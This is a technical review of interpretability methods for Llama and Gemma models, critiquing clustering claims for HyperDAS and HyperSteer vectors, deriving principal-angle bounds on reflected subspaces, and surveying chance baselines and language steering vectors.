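Suppose the instruction is "Localize the latitude of the city" but the base prompt is about the city's country. The correct answer is still "Austria", because changing the latitude should not change the country. A hypernetwork that can use all the activations of the base prompt can easily get this right by detecting that the prompt is about a country, comparing this with "latitude" in the instruction, and putting all its weight on the "self" row. When the prompt and the instruction match, it can swap in anything that carries the source city's answer. It would then do well on both Cause and Iso without finding a subspace for latitude.

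Sun and colleagues observed this shortcut in training and prevented it with a mask that hides every token of the base prompt starting at the mention of the attribute. In the Vienna example, the mask hides the words "country of". The hypernetwork can't use the activations of these tokens or intervene on them. The activation at "nna" contains no information about these words because they come later in the prompt.

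The hypernetwork therefore has to produce v without access to the later part of the prompt, which determines whether the answer should be the country, the language or the latitude. To do well in all these cases, it needs a subspace that, when swapped, changes one answer and preserves the others. Without the mask, a cluster of latitude vectors might have been unrelated to latitude. The mask leaves the instruction visible, so the clusters could still come from the attribute's name alone.

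### How Sun and colleagues trained it

Training has the same goal as in DAS but adjusts the hypernetwork as well as the shared matrix. The training data for cities had 34,899 examples in which the answer should change and 49,500 in which it should not. Sun and colleagues trained one hypernetwork for all six city attributes and a separate one for each of the other entity types.

A hard choice between tokens is difficult to train by gradient descent, so during training a base token can receive a weighted mixture of activations from several source tokens. The sparsity loss, an additional error term, pushes the weights towards one source token for each base token. In testing, HyperDAS keeps only one-to-one pairings.

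The strength of the sparsity loss strongly affected the mechanism the hypernetwork learned. Sun and colleagues trained it on occupations with no sparsity loss, with a suitable amount and with too much. All three versions reached a Disentangle score of about 94% when they could use mixtures. With no sparsity loss, the hypernetwork copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt. With too much, it built each new activation by blending all the others, which Sun and colleagues consider closer to steering or editing the model than to finding what the model already represents. Both of these versions failed when the test required one-to-one pairings. A high score under the training conditions was therefore no evidence that the hypernetwork had found an attribute's subspace.

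### The plot and the cosines

Sun and colleagues ran PCA on the reflection vectors from all correct predictions about cities, and the plot shows groups by attribute.

They also averaged the cosine similarity between vectors for every pair of attributes, including each attribute paired with itself. Similarity was high between all vectors for the same type of entity, and higher still when both vectors were for the same attribute. Latitude and longitude vectors were very similar to each other.

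Sun and colleagues give two sample sizes for the cosines. In the text, they write that they drew 1,000 vectors per attribute, and in the caption of the cosine map they write that they used 100,000 samples from each. The second number can't refer to different test examples, because the test set is much smaller:

| Attribute | Answer should change | Answer should stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1,544 | 1,655 | 3,199 |
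| Language | 1,252 | 1,655 | 2,907 |
| Continent | 1,658 | 1,655 | 3,313 |
| Timezone | 1,144 | 1,655 | 2,799 |
| Latitude | 743 | 1,655 | 2,398 |
| Longitude | 675 | 1,655 | 2,330 |

The caption may refer to 100,000 pairs of vectors. A thousand vectors for one attribute form 499,500 pairs with one another and a million pairs with the thousand vectors for another attribute, so 100,000 pairs would have been available. Whatever the number refers to, all these vectors came from fewer than 17,000 test examples.

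The table also affects how to interpret "correct predictions", because in more than half of the test examples a prediction counts as correct if the answer stays the same. A reflection vector that selects an irrelevant subspace would pass these examples, since swapping that subspace wouldn't change the answer. For longitude, they make up 71% of the test examples. A plot of only the examples in which the answer changed as intended would be better evidence of where the model represents longitude.

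### What Sun and colleagues concluded

Sun and colleagues suggest that the clusters might explain why the method works, "as different attributes are localized into different subspaces of the entity representation". That explanation is about Llama3-8B, but the plot shows only that the hypernetwork's vectors vary with the attribute in the instruction.

The cosines are hard to reconcile with a different subspace for every attribute. In the caption of the cosine map, Sun and colleagues write that HyperDAS learned a highly similar subspace for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues described as largely unrelated apart from being the same kind of number. Llama3-8B might represent both coordinates in nearly the same subspace, or the hypernetwork might produce similar subspaces because the two instructions are similar. If the subspaces nearly coincide, swapping Vienna's latitude for that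 of Paris should often change Vienna's longitude too. Testing this requires the Iso score for this pair, because an average over all six attributes could hide the problem.

The high cosines between different attributes don't show that the attributes share a subspace either. In the toy example, country and language had perpendicular subspaces, but their reflection vectors still had a cosine of 0.5 because of the shared starting row. Part of the similarity among the real vectors could have the same cause.

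HyperDAS outperformed the previous best method on RAVEL, with a mean Disentangle score of 84.7% against 76.0%, but one variant suggests that tighter clustering does not necessarily mean better performance. When Sun and colleagues removed the cross-attention, which connects the hypernetwork to the target model's activations, Cause fell only from 70.8% to 68.2%, while Iso fell from 93.9% to 83.9%. In this variant, v presumably depends on the instruction alone. If so, every country vector would be identical and each attribute would be a single point in the plot, the tightest clustering possible, even though the swaps disturbed other attributes more often.

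Sun and colleagues warn that supervised training can reward methods for "hacking" evaluations without uncovering causal structure, and they present the mask and the sparsity loss as safeguards. They also note that HyperDAS can succeed only if the model represents the attribute linearly.

### HyperSteer and its "negative" result

Five of HyperDAS's seven authors also worked on *HYPERSTEER*, in which Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork to turn a steering prompt, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector Δ. This vector is added to the target model's activations so that the model answers a base prompt, such as a request to explain how to sort a list of numbers, in the way the steering prompt describes.

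The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the target model with some of the later layers removed. A small additional network converts the hypernetwork's final activation at the last token of the steering prompt into Δ. Training uses the same kind of objective as *AXBENCH* but adjusts the hypernetwork instead of a single vector. The training data, also from *AXBENCH*, contained about 16,000 steering prompts with 72 base prompts for each. The target models were the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and the intervention was on every token at layer 20.

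Sun, Baskaran and colleagues compared three variants. The "no context" variant receives only the steering prompt, so it produces the same vector for a concept whatever the base prompt is. The second also receives the base prompt as text. The third uses cross-attention to the target model's activations on the base prompt, in a simplified form of the HyperDAS design. With the larger model, the variants scored 0.633, 0.760 and 0.934 respectively on steering prompts absent from training. The scale runs from 0 to 2 and combines fluency with how well the response follows each prompt.

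| | HyperDAS | HyperSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama3-8B | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B |
| Input to the hypernetwork | Instruction naming an attribute, activations on two prompts | Steering prompt and, in the best variant, activations on one prompt |
| Use of the vector | Selects the subspace to swap | Added to the activations |
| Tokens changed | Those the hypernetwork selects | All |
| Vectors in the PCA plot | All correct predictions for six city attributes | 2,500, for ten concepts |

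For the geometric analysis, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues generated 2,500 vectors with the cross-attention variant, 250 for each of ten concepts absent from training, including Java interfaces, legal terminology, mathematical notation and employment contracts. They plotted the vectors with PCA and t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that near neighbours in the full space stay close together. They also mapped the cosine similarities within and between concepts, for this variant and for the one without context.

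The cross-attention vectors for the same concept were strongly aligned, and those for different concepts were somewhat similar. Similarity between concepts was generally weaker in the variant without context. Similarity within a concept can't be compared across the two variants, because the variant without context gives every example of a concept the same vector, so their cosine similarity is always exactly 1. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues write that the additional conditioning weakens the similarity between concepts in the cross-attention variant, which seems inconsistent with their own comparison.

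They then report a negative result from initial experiments on whether "geometric structure emerges among steering vectors sharing a concept". This is puzzling given the strong alignment within concepts. They might mean that the vectors didn't form a separate group for each concept, or that the 250 vectors for one concept had no further structure among themselves, for instance by the topic of the base prompt. The second meaning would be consistent with the strong alignment, but the wording allows either.

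Even the first meaning is compatible with the cosines. Suppose every vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one common to all vectors, with a squared length of 8, and two that depend on the concept and the base prompt respectively, each with a squared length of 1. If the ten concept parts are perpendicular to one another and the prompt parts average to zero, the mean cosine is 0.9 within a concept and 0.8 between concepts. PCA removes the common part. The variance due to the concepts then spreads over nine dimensions, with 0.1 in each. If the prompt parts vary along only two directions, those directions have a variance of 0.5 each and become the two axes of the plot. The ten concepts would then lie on top of one another, despite a within-concept cosine of 0.9. This can't be the whole explanation if t-SNE also failed to separate the concepts. In the example, a vector's nearest neighbours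 have the same concept and a similar prompt, so t-SNE would probably keep the concepts apart.

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues think they got the negative result probably because the prompts in their evaluation are very similar in meaning. Relatedly, they attribute the similarity between concepts to the templates and linguistic structure that the prompts share. Their attention maps offer some support, since the steering prompt's tokens tended to attend to the same few tokens of the base prompt throughout the hypernetwork, which could add a similar component to the vectors for every concept. But they don't report an experiment that varies the similarity of the prompts. One could generate vectors for all ten concepts from the same base prompts and then subtract, for each base prompt, the average over the concepts. If the vectors then grouped by concept, this would support their explanation.

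The scores are another reason not to treat tidy clusters as a sign of good vectors. The variant without context produces vectors that agree perfectly within each concept, but it steers much less well than the cross-attention variant, whose vectors vary with the base prompt. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed cross-attention from HyperDAS. In both systems, some of the variation within a group probably helps the vectors work.

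### Later work

As of October 2026, neither analysis appears to have a published replication or direct critique. Later papers treat HyperSteer mainly as a competing method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, includes it among the hypernetwork-based methods, alongside the newer FLAS.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces FLAS, a method that moves an activation in several small steps and recomputes the direction at each step, instead of adding one vector. Activations followed curved paths that differed considerably from token to token. The paper concludes that the geometric assumptions behind much earlier work on steering are incomplete. HyperSteer represents each example by a single vector for all tokens, so a plot of its vectors would not show such differences between tokens.

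Another option is to compare the changes that an intervention causes in the target model, rather than the vectors that a hypernetwork outputs. *MetaSteer* (2026) takes this approach for 150 concepts on six models. For each concept, it averages the change that its learned intervention causes in the last layer's activation:

d = average over prompts i of [h(i, with concept) − h(i)]

It then computes the cosine between d and the difference in means for the same concept. For HyperDAS, the corresponding quantity would be RᵀR(h′ − h), the change that the swap makes to the activation. For a given pair of activations, this change is the same for any two reflection vectors that select the same subspace.

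Both analyses would also need repeating with newly trained hypernetworks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors that make a meaningless codename stand for a real concept, such as "City 12345" for London. Repeating the training for one concept with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. These vectors were trained individually, so the result doesn't apply directly to a hypernetwork, which generates all its vectors from the same set of weights.

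## How far apart the subspaces behind two clusters are

Reflection vectors that are far apart in a plot can still select the same subspace, so the clusters that Sun and colleagues found don't show whether HyperDAS uses different subspaces for country and language. Finding out requires comparing the subspaces themselves. Because of how the hypernetwork builds them, any two share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions.

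### Principal angles and overlap

One angle describes how far apart two lines through the origin are, while comparing two k-dimensional subspaces takes k principal angles, each between 0 and 90 degrees. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. An angle of 0 means the subspaces share a direction, and if all k angles are 90 degrees, the subspaces are perpendicular.

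To compute the angles, take k perpendicular directions of length 1 from each subspace and write them as the rows of two matrices, U and V. The singular values of UVᵀ (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes) are the cosines of the principal angles. A common one-number summary is the overlap

tr(P₁P₂)/k

where P₁ = UᵀU and P₂ = VᵀV project onto the two subspaces, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The overlap equals the average of the squared cosines, so it is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

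For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, √3/2). UVᵀ then has 1 and 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The principal angles are 0 degrees, because the planes share a line, and 60 degrees, because one plane is tilted by that much from the other. The overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

The angles are worth reporting alongside the overlap, because 127 angles of 0 degrees and one right angle still give an overlap of 99.2%. Small angles are hard to compute accurately from cosines, because the cosine barely changes near 0 degrees. If a cosine that should be 1 comes out as 0.999, the computed angle is 2.6 degrees instead of 0. Library functions such as SciPy's subspace_angles avoid this by using sines for small angles.

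### What a reflection can change

Sun and colleagues give the equation R = R′H but don't work out how far it can move a subspace. The following derivation is not theirs and uses only that equation. It applies to the released code only if the code, like the equation, applies one reflection per example to one shared R′.

Let S be the base subspace, which consists of all combinations of the rows of R′, and let v have length 1. The reflection turns any vector s into

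Hs = s − 2(v·s)v

If s is perpendicular to v, then v·s = 0, so the reflection leaves s unchanged. The vectors in the k-dimensional subspace S that are perpendicular to v form a subspace of at least k − 1 dimensions, so S and its reflection share at least k − 1 dimensions.

That leaves at most one direction that can move. Let a be the projection of v onto S, and let p be the squared length of a. If p isn't 0, the direction that moves is u = a/√p. Since v·u = √p, the reflection turns u into u − 2√p v, and the cosine between the old and new directions is

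u·Hu = 1 − 2p

A subspace that contains u also contains −u, so the sign doesn't matter. S and its reflection therefore differ by a single principal angle, with cosine |1 − 2p|.

If S is the plane of the first two axes, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Reflection vector v | p | Angle between S and its reflection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0° |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0° |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0° |
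| (0, 1/2, √3/2) | 1/4 | 60° |
| (0, 1/√2, 1/√2) | 1/2 | 90° |

The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all select S, although they are perpendicular to one another. In any number of dimensions, a reflection vector leaves S unchanged if it lies inside S or is perpendicular to it. With k = 128, 4,096 mutually perpendicular reflection vectors can therefore select the same subspace, with 128 inside S and 3,968 perpendicular to it. Reversing or rescaling any of these vectors doesn't change the subspace it selects.

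For a random v in 4,096 dimensions, p is on average 128/4,096, or 1/32. One angle between the subspaces is then about 20 degrees (cosine 0.94), and the other 127 are 0. A trained hypernetwork can change S more by producing vectors with p close to 1/2, which replace one direction of S almost completely. Sun and colleagues don't report p, although it can be computed from R′ and the vectors. If p is close to 0 or 1 for every attribute, the clusters have almost no effect on which subspace HyperDAS swaps.

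### Two attributes, two reflections

Let v₁ be a reflection vector for country and v₂ one for language. Both reflections leave unchanged every direction in S that is perpendicular to both vectors, and these directions span at least k − 2 dimensions. Sun and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions and settled on 128. The country and language subspaces therefore share at least 126 of 128 dimensions, an overlap of at least 98.4%. With one vector for each of the six city attributes, all six subspaces share at least 122 dimensions.

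In the toy example with Vienna and Paris, two reflections produced perpendicular subspaces for country and language. This is possible only when the base subspace has one or two dimensions. It had one in the example, but at k = 128 no pair of reflections can produce perpendicular subspaces.

Reflecting the language subspace with v₂ gives back S, and reflecting S with v₁ gives the country subspace. Together, the two reflections rotate the language subspace onto the country subspace, in the plane that contains v₁ and v₂, by twice the angle between the vectors. No principal angle between the two subspaces can be larger than this rotation angle. If the vectors have a cosine of 0.99, they are about 8 degrees apart, and the subspaces differ by at most about 16 degrees.

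A high cosine between two reflection vectors is evidence that their subspaces are similar, but we can't infer from a low cosine that the subspaces differ. Two random reflection vectors are nearly perpendicular, yet the subspaces they select differ in only two angles, each about 20 degrees, so the subspaces overlap by 99.8%.

Sun and colleagues write that HyperDAS learns a different subspace for each attribute, but any two of these subspaces can differ in at most two dimensions out of 128. They also single out latitude and longitude as having highly similar subspaces, but by the overlap measure, every pair of attributes does.

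### What else could separate the attributes

HyperDAS changed attributes separately to a considerable extent, so there must be some difference between how they are represented or edited. Swapping either the country subspace or the language subspace replaces the values in at least 126 dimensions that the two share. If those dimensions held the city's country in a form that Llama3-8B uses, a swap meant to change the language would usually change the country too.

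One possibility is that the few dimensions that differ are responsible for the effect. A reflection with p = 1/2 takes one direction out of S and puts another in. It could help by adding a direction that encodes the country, or by removing one that encodes the language. A single direction could be enough even for an attribute with 158 values, because the hypernetwork can use the activations for both prompts and so could choose, for each pair of cities, a direction along which those two cities differ. The subspace would then depend more on the pair of cities than on the attribute. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cause fell only slightly when Sun and colleagues removed the cross-attention that gives the hypernetwork this information.

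The choice of tokens could also separate the attributes. The hypernetwork turns the instruction into one vector, the concept encoding, and uses it both to compute v and to score the pairs of tokens. Changing "country" to "language" in the instruction can therefore change where HyperDAS intervenes as well as which subspace it swaps. If Llama3-8B used one token of a city's name for the country and another for the language, HyperDAS could change either attribute using the same subspace. Sun and colleagues counted which tokens HyperDAS selected but pooled the counts over all six attributes, so the counts don't show whether the choice depends on the attribute.

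In one of their ablations, they removed the matrix R and swapped the whole activation, which left the choice of tokens as the only way to treat attributes differently. This version almost never changed an answer (Cause dropped to 0.8%, while Iso was 97.4%), so token selection was not enough by itself. However, training may have converged on changing nothing because that is an easy way to get a high Iso score, and the result doesn't rule out that token selection helps when the swap is confined to a subspace.

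A direct test would be to run HyperDAS on the same pair of prompts, once for country and once for language, then swap the token pairs between the two runs while keeping each run's v. If the attribute that changes is the one v was produced for, the few dimensions in which the subspaces differ matter. If it is the one the token pairs were chosen for, the clusters of reflection vectors have little to do with which attribute changes.

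### What to expect by chance

Separate DAS runs, one per attribute, have no such limit. Each run learns its own R, so the overlap between two of the resulting subspaces can be anything from 0 to 1. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated subspaces are nearly perpendicular, so a low overlap doesn't by itself show that the model keeps the attributes apart.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d, which is ±0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. If one direction is the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. By the same reasoning, a random direction has an average squared projection of k/d onto a k-dimensional subspace, so two random k-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of k/d.

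| Dimensions of each subspace, out of 4,096 | Average overlap by chance | Approximate smallest principal angle |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8% | 80° |
| 128 | 3.1% | 70° |
| 512 | 12.5% | 49° |
| 2,048 | 50% | close to 0° |

In a 4,096-dimensional space, chance predicts an overlap of 3% between two 128-dimensional subspaces and 50% between two 2,048-dimensional ones. In a smaller space, the expected overlap rises faster as the subspaces gain dimensions. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use the overlap to compare the leading directions of variation among sets of 15 words, where chance gives 20% for three directions. They subtract this baseline, k/15 for k directions, before they judge the agreement, and they also compare the agreement with what they get after shuffling the words.

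Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the variance of the directions sparse autoencoders extract from language models falls off from one principal component to the next roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. If the variance along the i-th of 4,096 components is proportional to 1/i, two unrelated vectors have a typical cosine of about ±0.14, as if the space had only 48 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 would then be unremarkable, but it would look like a strong relationship against the baseline of ±0.016, which assumes an even spread. A safer baseline comes from the model itself, for instance from steering vectors computed after shuffling the labels.

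### Perpendicular directions for related concepts

The most detailed dispute over what chance explains began with work on categories such as "animal" and "mammal". A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its last-layer activation with a fixed vector for that token, the unembedding vector γ(y). *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studied these vectors in Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions. The paper took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and estimated one vector for each category from its words.

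They had a reason to expect right angles. Adding a vector ℓ to the last activation changes the log-odds between two tokens, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, by

ℓ·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

A vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. It must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between any two animal words, and also to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal". In Gemma, the cosine between a category's vector and such a subcategory-minus-category difference was close to 0. Consistent with this, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs of words.

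These angles depend on a choice of coordinates. Before measuring them, Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Any invertible linear map can be applied to the unembedding vectors without changing the model's probabilities, as long as the activations are adjusted to compensate. The model's outputs therefore don't determine whether two directions at the last layer are perpendicular.

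*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2024 post, argues that whitening and high dimension produce the right angles almost regardless of meaning. Its main example is a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular, so they can serve as the axes. An invented category contains a, b and c, and its subcategory contains only a. Each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, so the larger category's vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting it from the subcategory's vector gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of these two results is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The predicted right angle appears because one set contains the other, even though the categories are meaningless.

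Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all of them perpendicular, but the post argues that the result still holds approximately. In the post's tests, Park and colleagues' code produced similar plots for emotion words, for categories of unrelated words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and for random, untrained unembedding vectors. The post estimates that a cosine is evidence about the model only if it is clearly smaller than 1/√d, which is about 0.022 for Gemma.

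One example in an earlier version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, was flawed. It presented joy and sadness as perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. In the comments, one of the researchers behind the WordNet study objected that the plot had not used a vector for joy. Estimating both vectors from the same word lists gave a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the chance level. The positive cosine is a problem for steering from sadness to joy by reversing a vector. According to the critics, the researchers explain that some contexts make both kinds of word more likely, so the two need not be opposites.

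Park and colleagues also added controls to their paper. Pairing each category with a random parent category gave cosines far from 0, so high dimension alone doesn't produce the right angles. But shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words left the cosines near 0, which supports the critics' point about nested sets. They then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that the words used for "mammal" were no longer all among those used for "animal". The cosine moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the original ones.

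A short calculation shows where a value like −0.2 comes from. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the parent category has three times as many words as the child, and each category's vector is the plain average of its own 70% sample. The cosine is then −0.19, because about 30% of the words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's, which makes the two averages less alike. The original vectors don't show this effect, which would be very unlikely unless the words in a real category had something in common. The split-sample test is therefore the strongest evidence in the dispute that the geometry reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* still calls the perpendicularity trivial, but this test isn't among its examples of results that chance would explain.

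A right angle can reflect meaning without reflecting how the model works. Nava and Wyart observed that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that the effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and repeated Park and colleagues' test on them. The cosines were again close to 0, though not exactly 0, and clearly different from those with shuffled parents. Nava and Wyart conclude that word statistics are enough to produce the pattern, without any mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their theory covers simple word vectors, and they leave open how it extends to the training of a transformer.

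Neither study applies directly to the middle layers, where HyperDAS works best. Park and colleagues note that their whitening method is valid only for the last layer and that the geometry of earlier layers is an open question. But the lesson about sets still applies to steering vectors for countries and languages, because the cities in France and the French-speaking cities are largely the same. Picking groups with no cities in common will change the angle for that reason alone, so a useful baseline has to preserve these overlaps. One can shuffle the activations among the cities, keep every list of cities unchanged, and recompute both vectors and their cosine.

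## Steering vectors for languages and countries

Researchers compute a difference-in-means vector directly from the target model's activations, without any training that could itself create clusters. If such vectors cluster by attribute, the clusters reflect how the model represents the texts used to compute them, though perhaps not the property the researcher had in mind. Several teams have computed these vectors for languages, countries and cultures, and most also tested how the vectors affect the model's output.

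### Language vectors and language families

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 32 languages. The researchers recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B on 10 million tokens of text per language. At each layer, they subtracted the source language's average activation from the target language's and scaled the result to length 1. They then asked the models 70 questions in each language and added a vector while the models answered. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer was in the target language and how relevant another language model judged it to be.

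On Llama, the vectors scored 84.5 out of 100 on average, compared with about 67 for instructing the model to answer in the target language. They failed for a few languages, with scores of 15.6 for Maltese and 32.9 for Georgian. An English instruction scored 68.7 for Maltese and 80.3 for Georgian, so Llama can write both languages and the low scores were due to the vectors.

The vectors grouped by language family, with high cosine similarity within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families. The average similarity over all pairs fell steadily through the network and was lowest in layers 22 to 32. From layer 14 on, linear classifiers identified the language with more than 99% accuracy. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that language-specific information is concentrated in the later layers, from about layer 16.

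Their steering results don't follow the same pattern. In early layers, a strength of 1 was enough for a score above 80, while around layer 20 the best strength was 5. Differences in means generally get longer with depth, so a vector scaled to length 1 is a smaller change, relative to the natural difference between two languages, in a late layer than in an early one. The lower strength needed in early layers therefore doesn't show that they represent language better.

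The directions that separate languages best were poor at steering. Vectors taken from linear classifiers scored 48.6 on average, and those from linear discriminant analysis scored 23.6. The comparison is not quite even, since these methods used far less text, but it suggests that a direction that cleanly separates languages may not control the language of the output.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found the same trend with depth in four models: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. They took 260 examples in each of ten languages and subtracted the English average from the average for each of the other nine. The resulting vectors had average cosines of about 0.6 to 1.0 in early layers and lower ones towards the output. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the two teams overlap and both used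 Llama-3.1 8B.

These cosines look high, but zero is the wrong baseline for vectors that all start from English. Suppose the averages for English, German and Korean are equally far from one another. They form an equilateral triangle, so the vectors from English to German and from English to Korean meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. More generally, if two languages are both at distance D from English and at distance E from each other, the cosine is

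1 − E²/(2D²)

If two languages are equally far from English, a cosine of 0.6 between their vectors means that the distance between them is 0.89 times their distance from English, so they are only slightly closer to each other than to English. At a cosine of 0.9, the ratio is 0.45. The shared starting point accounts for a large part of the similarity between any two vectors, but it doesn't explain why similarity falls with depth or why related languages are more similar than unrelated ones.

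In all four models, Kang and colleagues got good language steering from the earliest of the four layers they tried. The vectors for different languages are most alike in early layers, yet adding the German or Korean vector still produces the intended language. Their shared part probably moves the model away from English, and the smaller part that differs must determine the new language. Two steering vectors with high cosine similarity can therefore have clearly different effects.

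Kang and colleagues also computed a vector for conciseness from 540 prompts, each with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". Its cosine similarity with the average language vector stayed near 0 in all layers, though it was slightly positive in late ones. They interpret this as language and conciseness occupying roughly perpendicular subspaces. Unrelated directions would give much the same angle, so this is weak evidence that the model separates the two attributes.

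Applying both vectors at once gave mixed results. On average, the combination generally did worse than asking for a short answer in the target language, and its performance varied considerably between languages. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' slight overlap in late layers, which was larger for languages that need more tokens. However, they added the two vectors at different layers (6 and 14 in the smaller Llama), so the cosine similarity within one layer doesn't directly show how much they interfere. The conciseness score also counts tokens, so if it compares a steered answer with an English one, a language that needs more tokens for the same content will score lower even when its answer is just as brief.

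### Two subspaces for the same eleven languages

A difference in means can represent only the average change between languages, but translation may also change each text in its own way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) measured how much of that change a small subspace can capture in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. The study used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset in English and ten other languages, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, and built two subspaces at every layer.

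MEAN-SVD, an existing method, computes the average activation for each language and finds the main directions along which the eleven averages differ. With eleven languages, there are at most ten such directions. The method treats each language as an offset that is the same for every problem.

The paper introduces the second method, DIFFPCA. For each problem, it subtracts the average over the eleven translations from each translation and scales each difference to length 1. It then runs PCA on the differences from all problems together. DIFFPCA assumes only that translation moves activations along the same few directions across problems, though the amount and sign may vary. It can find more than ten directions.

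For example, suppose translating one problem from English to Japanese changes its activation by (2, 1), and translating another changes it by (2, −1). The average change is (2, 0), so MEAN-SVD finds the first axis and misses the second. DIFFPCA finds both, with 80% of the variance on the first axis and 20% on the second.

The test measures how much of each translation difference v lies in a subspace:

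ρ(v) = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In the example, the first axis captures 4/5 of each difference. If every activation were the sum of a problem part and a language part, the problem part would cancel in v, and the ten MEAN-SVD directions would capture 100%.

Punglia and colleagues tested the subspaces on activations from MGSM, a separate set of 250 grade-school problems in the same languages. The subspaces captured the least a little past the middle of each model, where both missed more than half of the change that translation makes. Ten MEAN-SVD directions captured between 24.0% and 44.8% of it, and ten DIFFPCA directions captured between 29.6% and 46.2%. In Qwen2.5, on MATH problems held out from the fitting, DIFFPCA captured 47.9% of the change with ten directions and 74.0% with a hundred.

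A hundred random directions captured only 2.8%, so MEAN-SVD and DIFFPCA both easily beat chance. PCA on all the activations, without language labels or matched translations, is a harder baseline. Ten of its components captured 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM, slightly more than MEAN-SVD (24.0% and 32.8%) and less than DIFFPCA. Punglia and colleagues conclude that capture alone doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language. PCA may also find language without labels, because each problem appears in eleven languages, which likely makes language one of the largest sources of variation in the data.

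They then removed each ten-dimensional subspace from the MGSM activations and tested whether a linear classifier could still identify the language. The table gives the percent accuracy of classifiers trained before the removal. Guessing would give about 9%.

| Model | MEAN-SVD removed | DIFFPCA removed | Unlabelled PCA removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100 |
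| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100 |

In three models, removing the language subspace disrupted the classifier trained beforehand, but removing the unlabelled components disrupted it about as much. New classifiers trained after the removal scored above 99.7% on held-out problems in every condition, so overfitting doesn't explain their accuracy.

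The change of dataset may partly explain why new classifiers could still identify the language after the directions were removed. On the MATH problems used for fitting, removing all ten MEAN-SVD directions makes the eleven language averages identical, so a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way can't learn to distinguish the languages. The new classifiers worked on MGSM, so they probably used differences between languages that the MATH averages don't contain. Removing a subspace fitted on one collection of texts can evidently leave most of the information about language in another.

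The last experiment changed Qwen2.5's activations while it processed the MGSM prompts. Following a method Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, Punglia and colleagues weakened the language component in the middle layers, where it might interfere with reasoning, and strengthened it in the upper layers, which produce the wording. They tried 37 configurations. The table shows the results without intervention, with the configuration that gave the most correct answers, and with the one that gave the most correct answers in the problem's language.

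| Intervention on Qwen2.5 | Correct (%) | Right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| MEAN-SVD, ten directions, half dose | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| MEAN-SVD, one direction, full dose | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

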